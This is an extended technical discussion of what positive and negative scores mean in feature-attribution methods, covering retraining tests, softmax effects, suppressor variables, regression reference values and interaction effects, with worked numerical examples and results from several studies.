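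Cai and colleagues present this increase as a theorem. Their proof assumes that the classes are equally common, that two of them share a feature that is more common than either class, and that removal takes the feature from every image of the rival class and from none of the target class. It also relies on a first-order approximation, which can fail even when these assumptions hold. For example, with three equally common classes, the feature might appear in every image of the rival, in a tenth of the target's images and in none of the third class. Removing it from the rival then lowers the feature's information about the target from about 0.13 to 0.05 bits, because its absence had been useful evidence for the target. The increase is more likely when there are many classes, since most of them then lack the shared feature.

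The stroke example also shows a limit of using ROAR to study negative scores. About two thirds of the stroke's final information came from the removal itself, so high accuracy after removal overstates how much information the original network got from the remaining pixels.

### A feature that raises a logit and lowers the probability

Negative scores often fall on the object itself. Cai and colleagues show that this is not necessarily a mistake when the target output is a probability. Suppose three classes start with equal logits, and a feature adds 1 to the first, 2 to the second and nothing to the third. The first class's probability falls from about 0.33 to 0.24, so the feature can receive a negative score for that class even though it raises the class's logit.

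| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit without the feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit with the feature | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability without the feature | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability with the feature | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

The feature contributes +1 to the first class's logit but about −0.089 to its probability. Similarly, a dog's ear could support "terrier" and still get a negative score for it because the ear supports "spaniel" more strongly.

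Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. If it adds $\xi_k$ to the logit of class $k$, and $p_k$ is that class's probability without the feature, the condition for class $y$ is

$$1 < e^{\xi_y} < \sum_{k \neq y} \frac{p_k}{1 - p_y}\, e^{\xi_k}$$

The first inequality means the feature raises the class's own logit. The second means the exponential of this increase is smaller than the average exponential of the rivals' logit changes, weighted by the rivals' probabilities. This inequality extends the comparison in the softmax derivative from a tiny change to the whole effect of a feature. In the example, $e^1$ is 2.72 and the rivals' average is 4.19, so the class's probability falls.

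The sign depends on which rival class was more likely beforehand. If the third class had initially been nine times as likely as the second, the average for the rival classes would be only 1.64, and the same feature would make the first class more likely.

Cai and colleagues' second theorem states that every weak positive contributor has a negative attribution to the probability. The proof assumes that the researcher can remove the feature perfectly, whereas real tests use a stand-in such as a black pixel. The theorem shows that negative scores on an object can be correct, but not that any particular score is. A noisy method can produce the same pattern by getting signs wrong, as Ancona and colleagues found on Inception V3.

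### Keeping the highest-scoring pixels

Cai and colleagues' main remedy is to reverse the order of removal. The test removes the lowest-scoring pixels and trains a new network on the rest, so higher accuracy now means a better explanation. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), the extended version of their paper, gives results for MNIST, CIFAR10 and STL10 with 90 per cent of the pixels removed. In each pair below, the first number is the accuracy with only the lowest-scoring tenth kept, as in ROAR, and the second is the accuracy with only the highest-scoring tenth kept.

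| Dataset | Random tenth | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.6 | 88.9 / 94.4 | 89.3 / 97.3 | 97.0 / 99.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 63.3 | 74.1 / 72.6 | 84.2 / 83.5 | 79.5 / 83.9 |
| STL10 | 60.2 | 62.2 / 60.4 | 65.9 / 62.7 | 60.7 / 72.0 |

Under ROAR, where lower accuracy is better, every method looks worse than random removal, although the difference for integrated gradients on STL10 is within the variation between runs. The same results are evidence that pixels with negative scores are not useless. On MNIST, accuracy was 97 per cent with only the tenth of the pixels that integrated gradients scored lowest, compared with 79 per cent with a random tenth.

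The difference within each pair is a rough check on the signs. Cai and colleagues suggest that if the lowest-scoring pixels are more useful than the highest-scoring ones, the method may have assigned signs wrongly. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad show this reversal on CIFAR10 and STL10, though the differences are small. With integrated gradients, the highest-scoring pixels are more useful on all three datasets.

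Keeping only the top pixels does not stop labels from leaking, because the choice of pixels still depends on the class. For example, a method could give the top score to a different corner of the image for each class. A new network could then infer the class from which corner was kept, and the method would do very well on the test without explaining anything.

A faster version of the test probably reduces this risk. It freezes the original network and retrains only the final layer, so the network has less freedom to learn a new code from the surviving pixels. It uses a tenth of the images and a tenth of the training passes, which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining.

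Cai and colleagues paired this version with a second test that removes pixels in order of absolute score, largest first. Good scores should give high accuracy in the first test and low accuracy in the second. In the second test, removing 90 per cent of the pixels using integrated gradients reduced accuracy on MNIST to 11.35 per cent, about what a network would get by always predicting "1". On CIFAR10, no method beat random removal at that level. The table gives the area between the two accuracy curves as removal rises from 10 to 90 per cent (larger is better).

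| Dataset | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 |
| CIFAR10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 |
| STL10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 |

These results are weaker support for integrated gradients than they appear. Cai and colleagues expected it to perform best because of its theoretical properties, and they treat the fact that it did as a sign that their tests work, so the same result can't also be independent evidence for the method. The tests also replace removed pixels with the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may favour it.

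Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels instead of removing them, and concluded that this test distinguished poorly between methods. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR seemed to distinguish better only because its comparison mixed signed scores with squares and variances. Squares and variances avoid the sign issue because they turn large negative scores into large positive ones, so the pixels with those scores are removed early.

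### Results on ImageNet

The larger experiments used ImageNet photographs and two pretrained classifiers, ResNet50 (a convolutional network) and SwinT (a transformer). Cai and colleagues added three methods. These included expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, and smoothed integrated gradients, which adds noise to the points along the path. The numbers are again areas between the curves.

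| Method | ResNet50 | SwinT |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient × input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated gradients did well on ResNet50 but hardly better than random on SwinT. Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. The output may be saturated along most of the path, so the average slope adds little information to the slope at a single point. The similar result for gradient × input fits this explanation. Alternatively, interactions between features may cancel along a straight path, as they do for $(x_1 - x_2)^2$. Adding noise to the path restored the method's performance, and they take this as support for the second cause. But noise also smooths out erratic gradients, and SmoothGrad did much better than plain gradients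 on SwinT, so the recovery could be due to smoothing instead.

With half the pixels removed at random, ResNet50's accuracy was 38.1 per cent. Keeping the half with the highest signed SmoothGrad scores gave only 31.9 per cent. Removing the half with the largest absolute scores cut accuracy to 18.5 per cent, so the size of the scores did identify pixels that mattered for accuracy. Many of those pixels probably had negative scores, as a dark ball does on a bright background. Keeping the pixels with the largest absolute scores would check this directly, but Cai and colleagues report no results for that test.

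Removing pixels by magnitude also has a weakness when features are redundant. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one, the other scores near zero and stays in the image, so a retrained network can use it instead. Freezing all but the final layer reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Huang and Liu object more broadly that retraining adds uncertainty because the result also depends on the training settings. Cai and colleagues tested only gradient-based methods on image classifiers, so their rankings may not apply to Shapley values or text.

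### Features that help without predicting the label

Cai and colleagues explain negative scores as coming from features that are informative about some class. A network can also use a feature that is unrelated to the label because it helps the network interpret another feature. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

Suppose a model estimates whether a skin lesion is malignant using two measurements from a photograph, the darkness $x_1$ of the lesion and the darkness $x_2$ of the healthy skin beside it. A shadow darkens both, so the model uses the difference, $f = x_1 - x_2$. If the lesion's pigment accounts for 3 units of darkness and the shadow adds 2, then $x_1$ is 5 and $x_2$ is 2. With a zero baseline, the contributions are +5 and −2, which sum to 3.

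The healthy skin's score of −2 corrects the lesion's +5, which includes the shadow. It isn't evidence against malignancy, because shadows fall equally on malignant and harmless lesions, so the healthy skin alone predicts nothing. With a baseline of 4 for the healthy skin, its contribution becomes +2, which would look like evidence for malignancy. Even the sign of the gradient depends on how the data record the shadow. If the second feature measured the amount of light instead, its gradient would be positive.

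Hooker and colleagues' demonstration of ROAR probably contains suppressors. They generated data with 16 features that all shared a source of noise, but only four depended on the label. They treated any ranking that put the other 12 first as the worst possible. Removing those 12 features without retraining quickly hurt the model's performance, which they attributed to the unfamiliar inputs. But the best linear model generally gives the 12 features non-zero weights, because they help it subtract the shared noise. Removing them therefore takes away information the model was using, even though none of them predicts the label by itself.

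Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attribution methods can distinguish informative features from uninformative ones. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 9,600 photographs, some with a translucent watermark. In one version of the data, the watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In a second it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. Networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. Their score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label.

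If attribution scores reflect information about the label, the watermark should score much higher in networks trained on data where it was informative than in those trained on data where it was balanced. Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute score inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image, using five methods that included integrated gradients and two forms of LRP. The ratio was around 2 when a test image had the watermark and around 1 when it didn't, regardless of the training data. The presence of the watermark explained 42 to 72 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method and the groups compared. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent.

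Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly follow visually prominent parts of the image. To see which visual property mattered, they reversed the brightness coding, giving dark pixels high numbers and bright pixels low ones. The pictures looked the same, but with Gradient SHAP and one form of LRP, the bright watermark now lowered the area's score. The same change occurred with integrated gradients in the first two groups of networks. Deconvolution and the other form of LRP still scored the watermark highly. At least some of the methods were therefore responding to the pixels' numerical values.

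The experiment can't show what negative scores contain, because Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every map. The signed scores for "dog" might have been consistently positive in a network that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs, but might have varied from image to image and averaged near zero in a network trained on balanced data. Absolute values would hide that difference, much as they hid the effect of random weights in the sanity-check dispute. Clark and colleagues also didn't establish that the second group of networks used the watermark as a suppressor rather than ignoring it. They used only one type of convolutional network, with each attribution method at its default settings.

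According to Clark and colleagues, researchers can identify a suppressor by combining a trained model with a separate statistical test of whether each feature is associated with the label. An attribution map alone can't identify one. In the skin example, the model uses the healthy skin, but a test would find no association between that skin's darkness and malignancy.

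## Whether regression calls for a different convention

A regression model has no classes, so a negative score can't be evidence for a rival class. If distance from the city centre contributes −30 to a predicted house price, it lowers the prediction by 30 compared with some baseline. Some researchers argue that direction therefore matters less in regression, because no output value corresponds to the predicted class. Others argue that it matters more, because the output is a quantity with a unit and the scores can be parts of that quantity.

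### Absolute scores in a benchmark

*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a benchmark of attribution methods for tabular data, keeps the sign of attributions for classification and drops it for regression. Its classifiers output the probability of the predicted label, so hiding features that support the label should lower the output. In regression, hiding an important feature may move the output either way, and neither direction counts as a deterioration. Sithakoul et al. argue that positive and negative contributions both determine the predicted value, so a ranking should start with the largest contributions of either sign. They therefore take the absolute value of each attribution and of the change in the prediction when they hide features.

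They support this with an experiment on Diamonds, a dataset of diamond prices with nine features. They trained XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, and scored the features of 1,000 diamonds with approximate Shapley values. They ranked the features by absolute score and by signed score, then worked down each ranking and recorded the average gap between the full prediction and the prediction from only some of the features. With absolute scores, the first features changed the gap most and later ones changed it less and less. With signed scores, the gap fell at the large positive scores, hardly moved at the small ones, and fell again at the large negative ones.

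The curve shows that features with large negative scores have large effects, but correct signs can produce the same shape, so it doesn't show that the signs are uninformative. Suppose weight contributes +6 to the price of a large diamond and −6 to the price of a small one, and the other features contribute almost nothing. A signed ranking puts weight first for the large diamond and last for the small one. Restoring the features in that order closes the large diamond's gap at the first step and the small diamond's at the last, so the average gap drops from 6 to 3, stays there, and then drops to 0. An absolute ranking puts weight first for both diamonds and closes both gaps at the first step.

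The absolute ranking does better in this example because it starts with scores of the appropriate sign for each diamond. A signed ranking could do the same by starting with the negative scores whenever the prediction is below the output at the baseline. Classifiers probably need this adjustment less often, because Sithakoul and colleagues always explain the most probable class, whose probability will usually be above its baseline value.

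The choice of metric also affects the comparison. In a model that adds up the effects of its features, hiding some of them changes the prediction by the sum of their contributions, and the benchmark records only the size of that change. When the test hides one feature, the change is largest for the feature with the largest absolute score, so ranking by magnitude necessarily scores best. It also scores best on the benchmark's monotonicity metric, which adds features one at a time and compares the sizes of the changes. But when the test hides several features, contributions with opposite signs cancel, and either ranking can score better. The table shows the change from hiding the top two of four features.

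| Contributions | Top two by signed score | Top two by absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| +5, +3, −4, −1 | 8 | 1 |
| +2, +1, −6, −5 | 3 | 11 |

In an additive model, the largest change always comes from taking features from one end of the signed order. No two features have scores that add up to more than the two highest or less than the two lowest. In the second row, starting from the negative end also gives 11. A user who wants the largest absolute change therefore still needs the signs, to avoid hiding features whose effects cancel.

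Regression tests can also keep the sign throughout. The test in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) replaces one input's features, one at a time, with those of another. It starts with the feature expected to raise the output most and finishes with the one expected to lower it most. The score is the signed area between the curve of outputs and a straight line joining its ends. The line is needed because a regression output rarely starts or finishes near zero, and the two inputs may even have the same prediction. In an additive model, ordering the features by signed Shapley value gives the largest possible area, and a random order gives zero on average. Interactions between features can make a different order better.

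The two tests give very different results for the contributions +2, +1, −6 and −5. If the starting output is 10, the final output is 2, and the straight line between them passes through 8, 6 and 4. The signed order takes the output through 12, 13 and 8, a total of 15 above the line, while the absolute order takes it through 4, −1 and 1, a total of 14 below. The absolute order, which scored 11 against 3 when only the size of the change counted, is now close to the worst possible.

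Each test favors the convention built into it, so we can't conclude from the benchmark that regression needs absolute values. But the results show that sorting features from the highest score to the lowest is a poor way to find the most influential ones, because half of them may be at the bottom of the list. When Hama and colleagues applied their signed test to house values in Bangalore and to particle physics data, Kernel SHAP (an approximation to Shapley values) did best overall, and integrated gradients came close with much less computation.

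### Units and reference values

Letzgus and colleagues think regression gives researchers more reason to keep the sign. A regression model predicts a quantity in dollars, years or kilojoules per mole, and a complete attribution method divides that quantity into parts with the same unit. A chemist can then see how much energy the model assigns to one bond, and a seller can see how much of a price comes from one component. Shares of a logit or a probability are harder to interpret, which may be why people who explain classifiers often use only a heatmap or a list of the top features. The absolute values of the attributions no longer add up to the prediction. Their squares don't either, and squaring also changes the unit, as it does in a rule for squaring interaction effects in regression.

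The user also has to say what the prediction is compared with. In a two-class model, naming the positive class settles this, but a regression model has no opposite class. Zero is rarely a natural reference, since people seldom ask why a house is worth more than zero dollars. Letzgus and colleagues want the user to include a reference value in the question, such as why an item is valued at 1,200 dollars when it usually sells for 1,000.

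Suppose a model predicts house prices in thousands of dollars from floor area in square metres and distance from the centre in kilometres:

$$\text{price} = 2 \times \text{area} - 10 \times \text{distance} + 100$$

A home of 120 square metres, 5 kilometres out, has a predicted price of 290. The table compares it with three other homes.

| Comparison home | Its price | Contribution of area | Contribution of distance | Sum |
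|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m², 2 km | 280 | +40 | −30 | +10 |
| 150 m², 8 km | 320 | −60 | +30 | −30 |
| 130 m², 8 km | 280 | −20 | +30 | +10 |

Both signs flip between the first row and the second because the home is larger and further out than the first comparison home, but smaller and closer in than the second. Absolute values would hide this reversal, showing 40 and 30 against one home and 60 and 30 against the other. Squaring would also change the units, turning a contribution of 40,000 dollars into 1.6 billion squared dollars.

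The third row shows that a reference value isn't always enough. The first and third comparison homes have the same price, 280, but the contributions have opposite signs because the homes have different features. The user therefore has to name a baseline home, or at least a method for choosing one, as well as a price.

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, found the same dependence in a network trained on simulated maps of surface temperature from 1850 to 2100. The network had to predict each year's global mean temperature without the natural variation between simulations. Its average error on new simulations was about 0.07 °C. For a map of 2022 it predicted 15.4 °C, and the researchers explained this prediction against four baselines.

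| Baseline map | Network's output | Difference to explain | Main pattern of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Mostly positive, strongest between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Positive over land and mid-latitude oceans |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Small, strongest in the North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Negative over most of the globe |

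Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, another approximation to Shapley values, gave almost identical maps for each baseline. The Himalayas were among the most important regions when the baseline was the nineteenth century, but not when it was zero. Their score was positive against the past and negative against the future. Absolute values alone would show that the region mattered in both of these comparisons, but not that 2022 was warmer than the past period and cooler than the future one.

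Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that regression may need several baselines, while one uninformative baseline should be enough for a classifier because its classes already supply the alternatives. This overstates the difference between the two tasks. When a classifier has many classes, the user still has to choose which one to compare against, and snow could be evidence for "wolf" relative to one class and evidence against it relative to another. In regression, the user similarly chooses an output value to compare against, but from a continuous range.

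### An auction with a reserve price

Letzgus and colleagues use an auction to show why attribution methods need some adjustment before they can use a reference value. Two people bid 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. With a reference value of 0 and a baseline of no bids, Shapley values attribute 650 of the price to the first bidder and 450 to the second, because either bid alone would have produced a sale. But if the seller won't accept less than 1,000, the reference value becomes 1,000, and the first bidder alone accounts for the extra 100.

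Getting this answer requires a baseline whose output is 1,000, not just subtracting 1,000 from the output. If both baseline bids are 1,000, the Shapley values are 100 and 0. If the first baseline bid is 0 and the second is 1,000, the values are 150 and −50, so the second bidder gets a negative score for bidding less than in the baseline. Averaging over many baselines reduces the influence of each one but takes more computation.

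Another solution is to cut the function off at the reference value $\tilde{y}$:

$$g^+(x) = \max\big(0,\ f(x) - \tilde{y}\big)$$

The user can then keep the baseline of no bids, and the Shapley values are 100 and 0. This works only if the reference value lies between zero and the prediction, and the cutoff may slightly distort the explanation.

Turning the problem into classification, and explaining why the price was above 1,000, would not settle how much to divide between the bidders, because many functions cross 1,000 at the same point as the price and differ everywhere else. For example, $P^2/1000$ has the same boundary, but at a price of 1,100 it equals 1,210, so there would be 210 to divide instead of 100.

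### Putting the reference value inside the network

LRP doesn't need a baseline input, but subtracting a constant from the output causes a related problem. The subtraction changes only a bias in the last layer, so the feature scores stay almost the same and don't account for the subtracted amount. Letzgus and colleagues propose two remedies.

The first method is to retrain the network to predict $f(x) - \tilde{y}$ for outputs near the reference value. The researcher freezes the bias in the last layer so that the network can't just learn to subtract a constant. This works with any architecture, but it requires suitable training data, and the resulting explanation is of a new network that may have learned different patterns from the original.

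The second, restructuring, rewrites the last layers without changing the function. It requires the network to end in a ReLU layer followed by a linear one. The auction fits this form, since for positive bids

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12 (x_1 + x_2)^+ + \tfrac12 (x_1 - x_2)^+ + \tfrac12 (x_2 - x_1)^+$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ sets negative values to zero. With bids of 1,100 and 900, the three units have activations of 2,000, 200 and 0. The first unit represents the general price level and supplies 1,000 of the price. The second represents the gap between the bidders and supplies only 100.

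Restructuring subtracts from each activation $a_j$ a reference activation $\tilde{a}_j$. Letzgus and colleagues find these by lowering all the activations by the same amount $t$, stopping at zero, until the remaining activations produce the reference value:

$$\tilde{a}_j = (a_j - t)^+, \qquad \sum_j w_j \tilde{a}_j = \tilde{y}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight from unit $j$ to the output. In the auction, $t$ is 100, which gives reference activations of 1,900, 100 and 0 and an output of exactly 1,000. The explanation covers only the amount subtracted, 100 from each of the first two units. Each of these units now contributes 50, so the general price level no longer outweighs the gap between the bidders by ten to one. A final step replaces each shifted unit with three ordinary ReLU units, so that LRP can pass the scores down to the inputs.

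The next table shows the result of using a version of LRP that multiplies positive weights by 3.5 and ignores biases. Scaling, the simplest alternative, multiplies the original scores by 100/1,100 so that they have the right sum.

| Method | Reference value | First bidder | Second bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP | 0 | 681 | 419 |
| Scaled LRP | 1,000 | 62 | 38 |
| LRP after restructuring | 1,000 | 93 | 7 |
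| Shapley values with the cutoff | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

Scaling keeps the original proportions, so it still credits the second bidder with over a third of a gain that bidder did not contribute to. When the prediction is above the reference value, scaling also can't change any feature's sign, even though both signs changed in the house-price example.

Letzgus and colleagues tested the methods on five small datasets with 4 to 13 features each, where they could calculate Shapley values for comparison. The table gives the error for reference values halfway between the network's output at an all-zero input and its highest prediction. Random scores with the right sum would have an error of 1.

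| Dataset | Scaling | Retraining | Restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of eight numbers | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Linear function | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Friedman (nonlinear function) | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Boston house prices | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Over all the reference values tested, restructuring had about 22 per cent less error than scaling, and retraining about 17 per cent less. Subtracting an equal share of the reference value from every feature did much worse, with errors as high as 47. The comparison used Shapley values with the cutoff, so it included only predictions above the reference value. It therefore gives little evidence of how accurate the methods are when the scores have to sum to a negative number.

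In the first of two larger demonstrations, a network estimated people's ages from photographs. Compared with a reference age of 10, nearly every part of a 96-year-old's face had a positive score. Compared with 80, the positive scores were mainly around the eyes. A baby's face had mostly negative scores, which became stronger as the reference age rose. The scores thus followed the difference between the predicted and reference ages, as they should when they sum to that difference. But in the convolutional layers, the researchers used a version of LRP that passes back only positive shares. This makes it harder for the scores to show that some features make a face look older while others make it look younger, so the uniform signs may partly come from the method.

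In the second demonstration, Letzgus and colleagues retrained SchNet, a network that predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms. With a reference value of zero, the explanation assigned much of the energy to individual atoms, which obscured the differences between bonds. When they instead used a reference value based on the average energy per atom in molecules with only single bonds, double bonds stood out. They also stretched one bond between carbon and oxygen. The scores around that bond fell sharply in the retrained network's explanation, and some became negative, while the original network's explanation hardly changed. However, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one 2.46. The two networks were about equally accurate on ordinary molecules but disagreed about the distorted one, so the clearer explanation was of a model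 that behaved differently from the original.

### A test with known equations

Researchers rarely know the correct signs for a trained regression model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using Lorenz-63, a set of three equations that meteorologists have long used to study chaos. The system's state, ($x$, $y$, $z$), traces a path around two lobes and occasionally crosses from one to the other. A network learned to forecast the state a short time ahead and explained over 99.9 per cent of the variance in test data.

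Because the equations are known, the researchers could use them instead of the network to calculate how fast each forecast value responds to each starting value. These derivatives were the reference for gradients. Multiplying them by the starting values gave the reference for gradient × input and LRP, and averaging them along a path from a baseline gave the reference for integrated gradients and Shapley values. The seven methods fell into these three groups, and each group matched its own reference best.

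Higgs and colleagues conclude that the sign distinguishes the groups of methods most sharply. Signed scores from the gradient group and the gradient × input group had correlations between −0.08 and 0.02, while absolute scores had correlations as high as 0.35. Taking absolute values made methods that measure different things look more alike. But signed scores also contain magnitude, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sign.

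The study's other measurements treat sign and size separately, and they support the opposite conclusion. The attribution methods gave the same sign as their own group's reference in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, and the same sign as the other attribution group's reference in 65 to 76 per cent. The correlation of absolute sizes fell much further, from 0.86–0.99 with their own group's reference to 0.19–0.33 with the other's, excluding one version of LRP. Sizes therefore distinguished these two groups better than signs did. The study supports keeping both parts of a score, but gives less support to the claim that sign is the more distinctive part.

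The exception was the version of LRP that passes back only positive shares, as in the face experiment. Its signed scores correlated with gradient × input at 0.68, compared with 0.95 for the other versions. Higgs and colleagues advise against using it when the direction of a regression score matters. They consider it reasonable in an earlier study that predicted radar reflectivity, where the output could not be negative and the researchers cared mainly about extreme values.

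Even so, they use magnitudes for their own overview maps. The network has three outputs, and they sum each input's absolute scores across all three. The resulting maps show that $y$ is the most important input overall, but not that it acts mainly through the forecast of $z$. They recommend that researchers examine the separate signed scores first and explain any decision to combine them.

### Ranking, explaining and auditing

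The two sides of this dispute partly have different tasks in mind. The absolute contribution is better for ranking inputs by influence, as Sithakoul and colleagues argue. It also keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling when they are averaged over a dataset. Higgs and colleagues describe a study by Kim and colleagues (2022) in which a small subset of the inputs to an air-pollution model accounted for about 80 per cent of the total LRP score. A new model trained on that subset alone was not significantly less accurate. This result is enough for choosing which measurements to collect, but it doesn't show that the model uses them in a physically correct way.

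An explanation of one prediction needs to give signed contributions in the output's unit and state the reference value and the baseline. A homeowner who asks why a home was valued at 290 wants to know that the extra floor area added 40 compared with a particular home nearby, and that the extra distance took off 30. The contributions should sum to the prediction minus the reference value, and Letzgus and colleagues recommend checking that they do.

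Checking a model against known science also requires a sign, usually that of the sensitivity. Suppose an economist wants to check that the house-price model lowers its estimate as distance increases. The contribution of distance can't be used for this check, because it was −30 against one home and +30 against another. The sensitivity is −10 in both cases, which has the expected sign. With a neural network, the economist would have to check the sensitivity's sign across the range of homes the model will value.

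Meteorologists have an independent standard for such audits, because many physical weather models come with software that calculates their sensitivities. Higgs and colleagues report mixed results from comparing AI weather models with physical ones. For the storm Xynthia, an AI model and a physical model were both most sensitive to the same narrow band of moisture. In another comparison, the AI model GraphCast was about ten times too sensitive to moisture, an error that a check of signs alone would miss.

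This kind of audit is needed even when a network predicts accurately. In the Lorenz-63 experiment, the network's explanations agreed least with the equations on the stable parts of the lobes, where its forecasts were most accurate. Small errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if it has learned the wrong response to its inputs. Near the crossing between the lobes, where errors grow quickly, the forecasts were worse but the sensitivities were closer to correct.

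## What the sign of an interaction means

Features can also affect an output jointly. In the phrase "not bad", the word "bad" lowers a sentiment classifier's score less than it would alone, because "not" reverses its meaning. An interaction effect is the difference between the features' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. It is positive when the joint effect is greater than that sum and negative when it is less, so its sign doesn't show whether the features raise or lower the output.

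### Two definitions

Suppose each of two features is either absent (0) or present (1), and all other features stay fixed. The interaction is then a finite difference between four outputs:

$$\Delta_{12} = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The interaction between two features equals the effect of adding the first when the second is present, minus the effect of adding the first when the second is absent. Swapping the two features gives the same number.

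For continuous features, the usual definition is the cross partial derivative, the rate at which the sensitivity to one feature changes as the other increases:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}$$

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) explains how the finite difference and the cross partial derivative are related. The four inputs in the finite difference form the corners of a rectangle. The difference divided by the rectangle's area approximates the cross partial derivative, more closely as the rectangle shrinks. Integrating the cross partial derivative over the rectangle gives the finite difference exactly. Both are zero everywhere if the function is a sum of separate functions of each feature.

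The definitions can give opposite signs at the same input, much as sensitivity and contribution can for a single feature. For $f = 3x_1x_2 - x_1^2x_2^2$, the cross partial derivative is $3 - 4x_1x_2$, which is −1 at $(1,1)$, while the finite difference between $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ is +2. Having both features raises the output by more than the sum of their separate effects, but at $(1,1)$ a small increase in one reduces the effect of increasing the other.

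### More or less than the sum of the parts

The next table shows how two words might change a sentiment score that starts at zero.

| Words | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliments that reinforce each other | +2 | +2 | +5 | +1 |
| Compliments that overlap | +2 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| Criticisms that overlap | −2 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| Criticisms that reinforce each other | −2 | −2 | −5 | −1 |

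The overlapping criticisms have a positive interaction even though they make the review look worse, both separately and together. Their separate effects sum to −4, but their combined effect is −3, so the interaction is +1.

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, found this pattern in DistilBERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. When several negative adjectives described the same noun, they interacted positively. Their explanation is that one negative adjective is enough to determine the classification, and each extra one matters less.

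An interaction can also explain why two influential features both have a score of zero. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, each feature alone raises the output from 0 to 1, but together they leave it at 0, so the interaction is $0 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -2$. Integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero at $(1,1)$ because the slopes are zero all along the straight path from $(0,0)$. The scores sum to the change in output, but a reader would conclude that neither feature affects the output.

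The XOR function is 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. Janizek and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that computes XOR and found that it gave the same scores whether both inputs were 1 or both were 0. Their interaction scores distinguished the two cases, with a negative interaction when both inputs were 1.

### Synergy and redundancy

Researchers often call a positive interaction synergy and a negative one redundancy, as *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) does for interactions based on Shapley values. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) similarly takes the sign to show whether features amplify or diminish each other's effects. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) interprets a negative interaction as two features moderating each other's influence, and suggests that in regression such interactions can show what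 limits a prediction.

These labels are correct for features that raise the output, but they are reversed for the overlapping criticisms, whose interaction is +1 even though each word reduces the other's effect. To interpret the sign of an interaction, a reader therefore also needs the signs of the separate effects.

Dividing the joint effect by the sum of the separate effects avoids this problem. The ratio is 0.75 for both overlapping pairs in the table and 1.25 for both reinforcing pairs. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports such ratios for a network trained on single-cell data. The researchers switched off the network's internal features three at a time, and the ratio was 0.59 for features from the same biological pathway. The joint effect was less than the sum in 94.1 per cent of 5,000 measurements and more than the sum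 in 0.14 per cent. The ratio is less useful when the separate effects have opposite signs, because their sum can be close to zero.

Different mechanisms can also produce the same negative interaction:

| Mechanism | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature is enough | +2 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| The second feature switches off the first | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
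| The features cancel, as in $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ | +1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) criticizes existing interaction scores for not showing whether two features substitute for each other or one switches the other off. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) therefore measures redundancy separately. Its redundancy score is high only when one feature alone has a strong effect and both together have about the same effect. Of the mechanisms in the table, only "either feature is enough" would score highly.

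In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue that one signed number can't represent all these possibilities. They instead give each feature three numbers, based on how much adding it to each possible set of other features reduces the model's loss (its prediction error). The smallest reduction is the feature's unique value. Redundancy is the reduction when the feature is alone minus the smallest reduction, and synergy is the largest reduction minus the reduction when the feature is alone.

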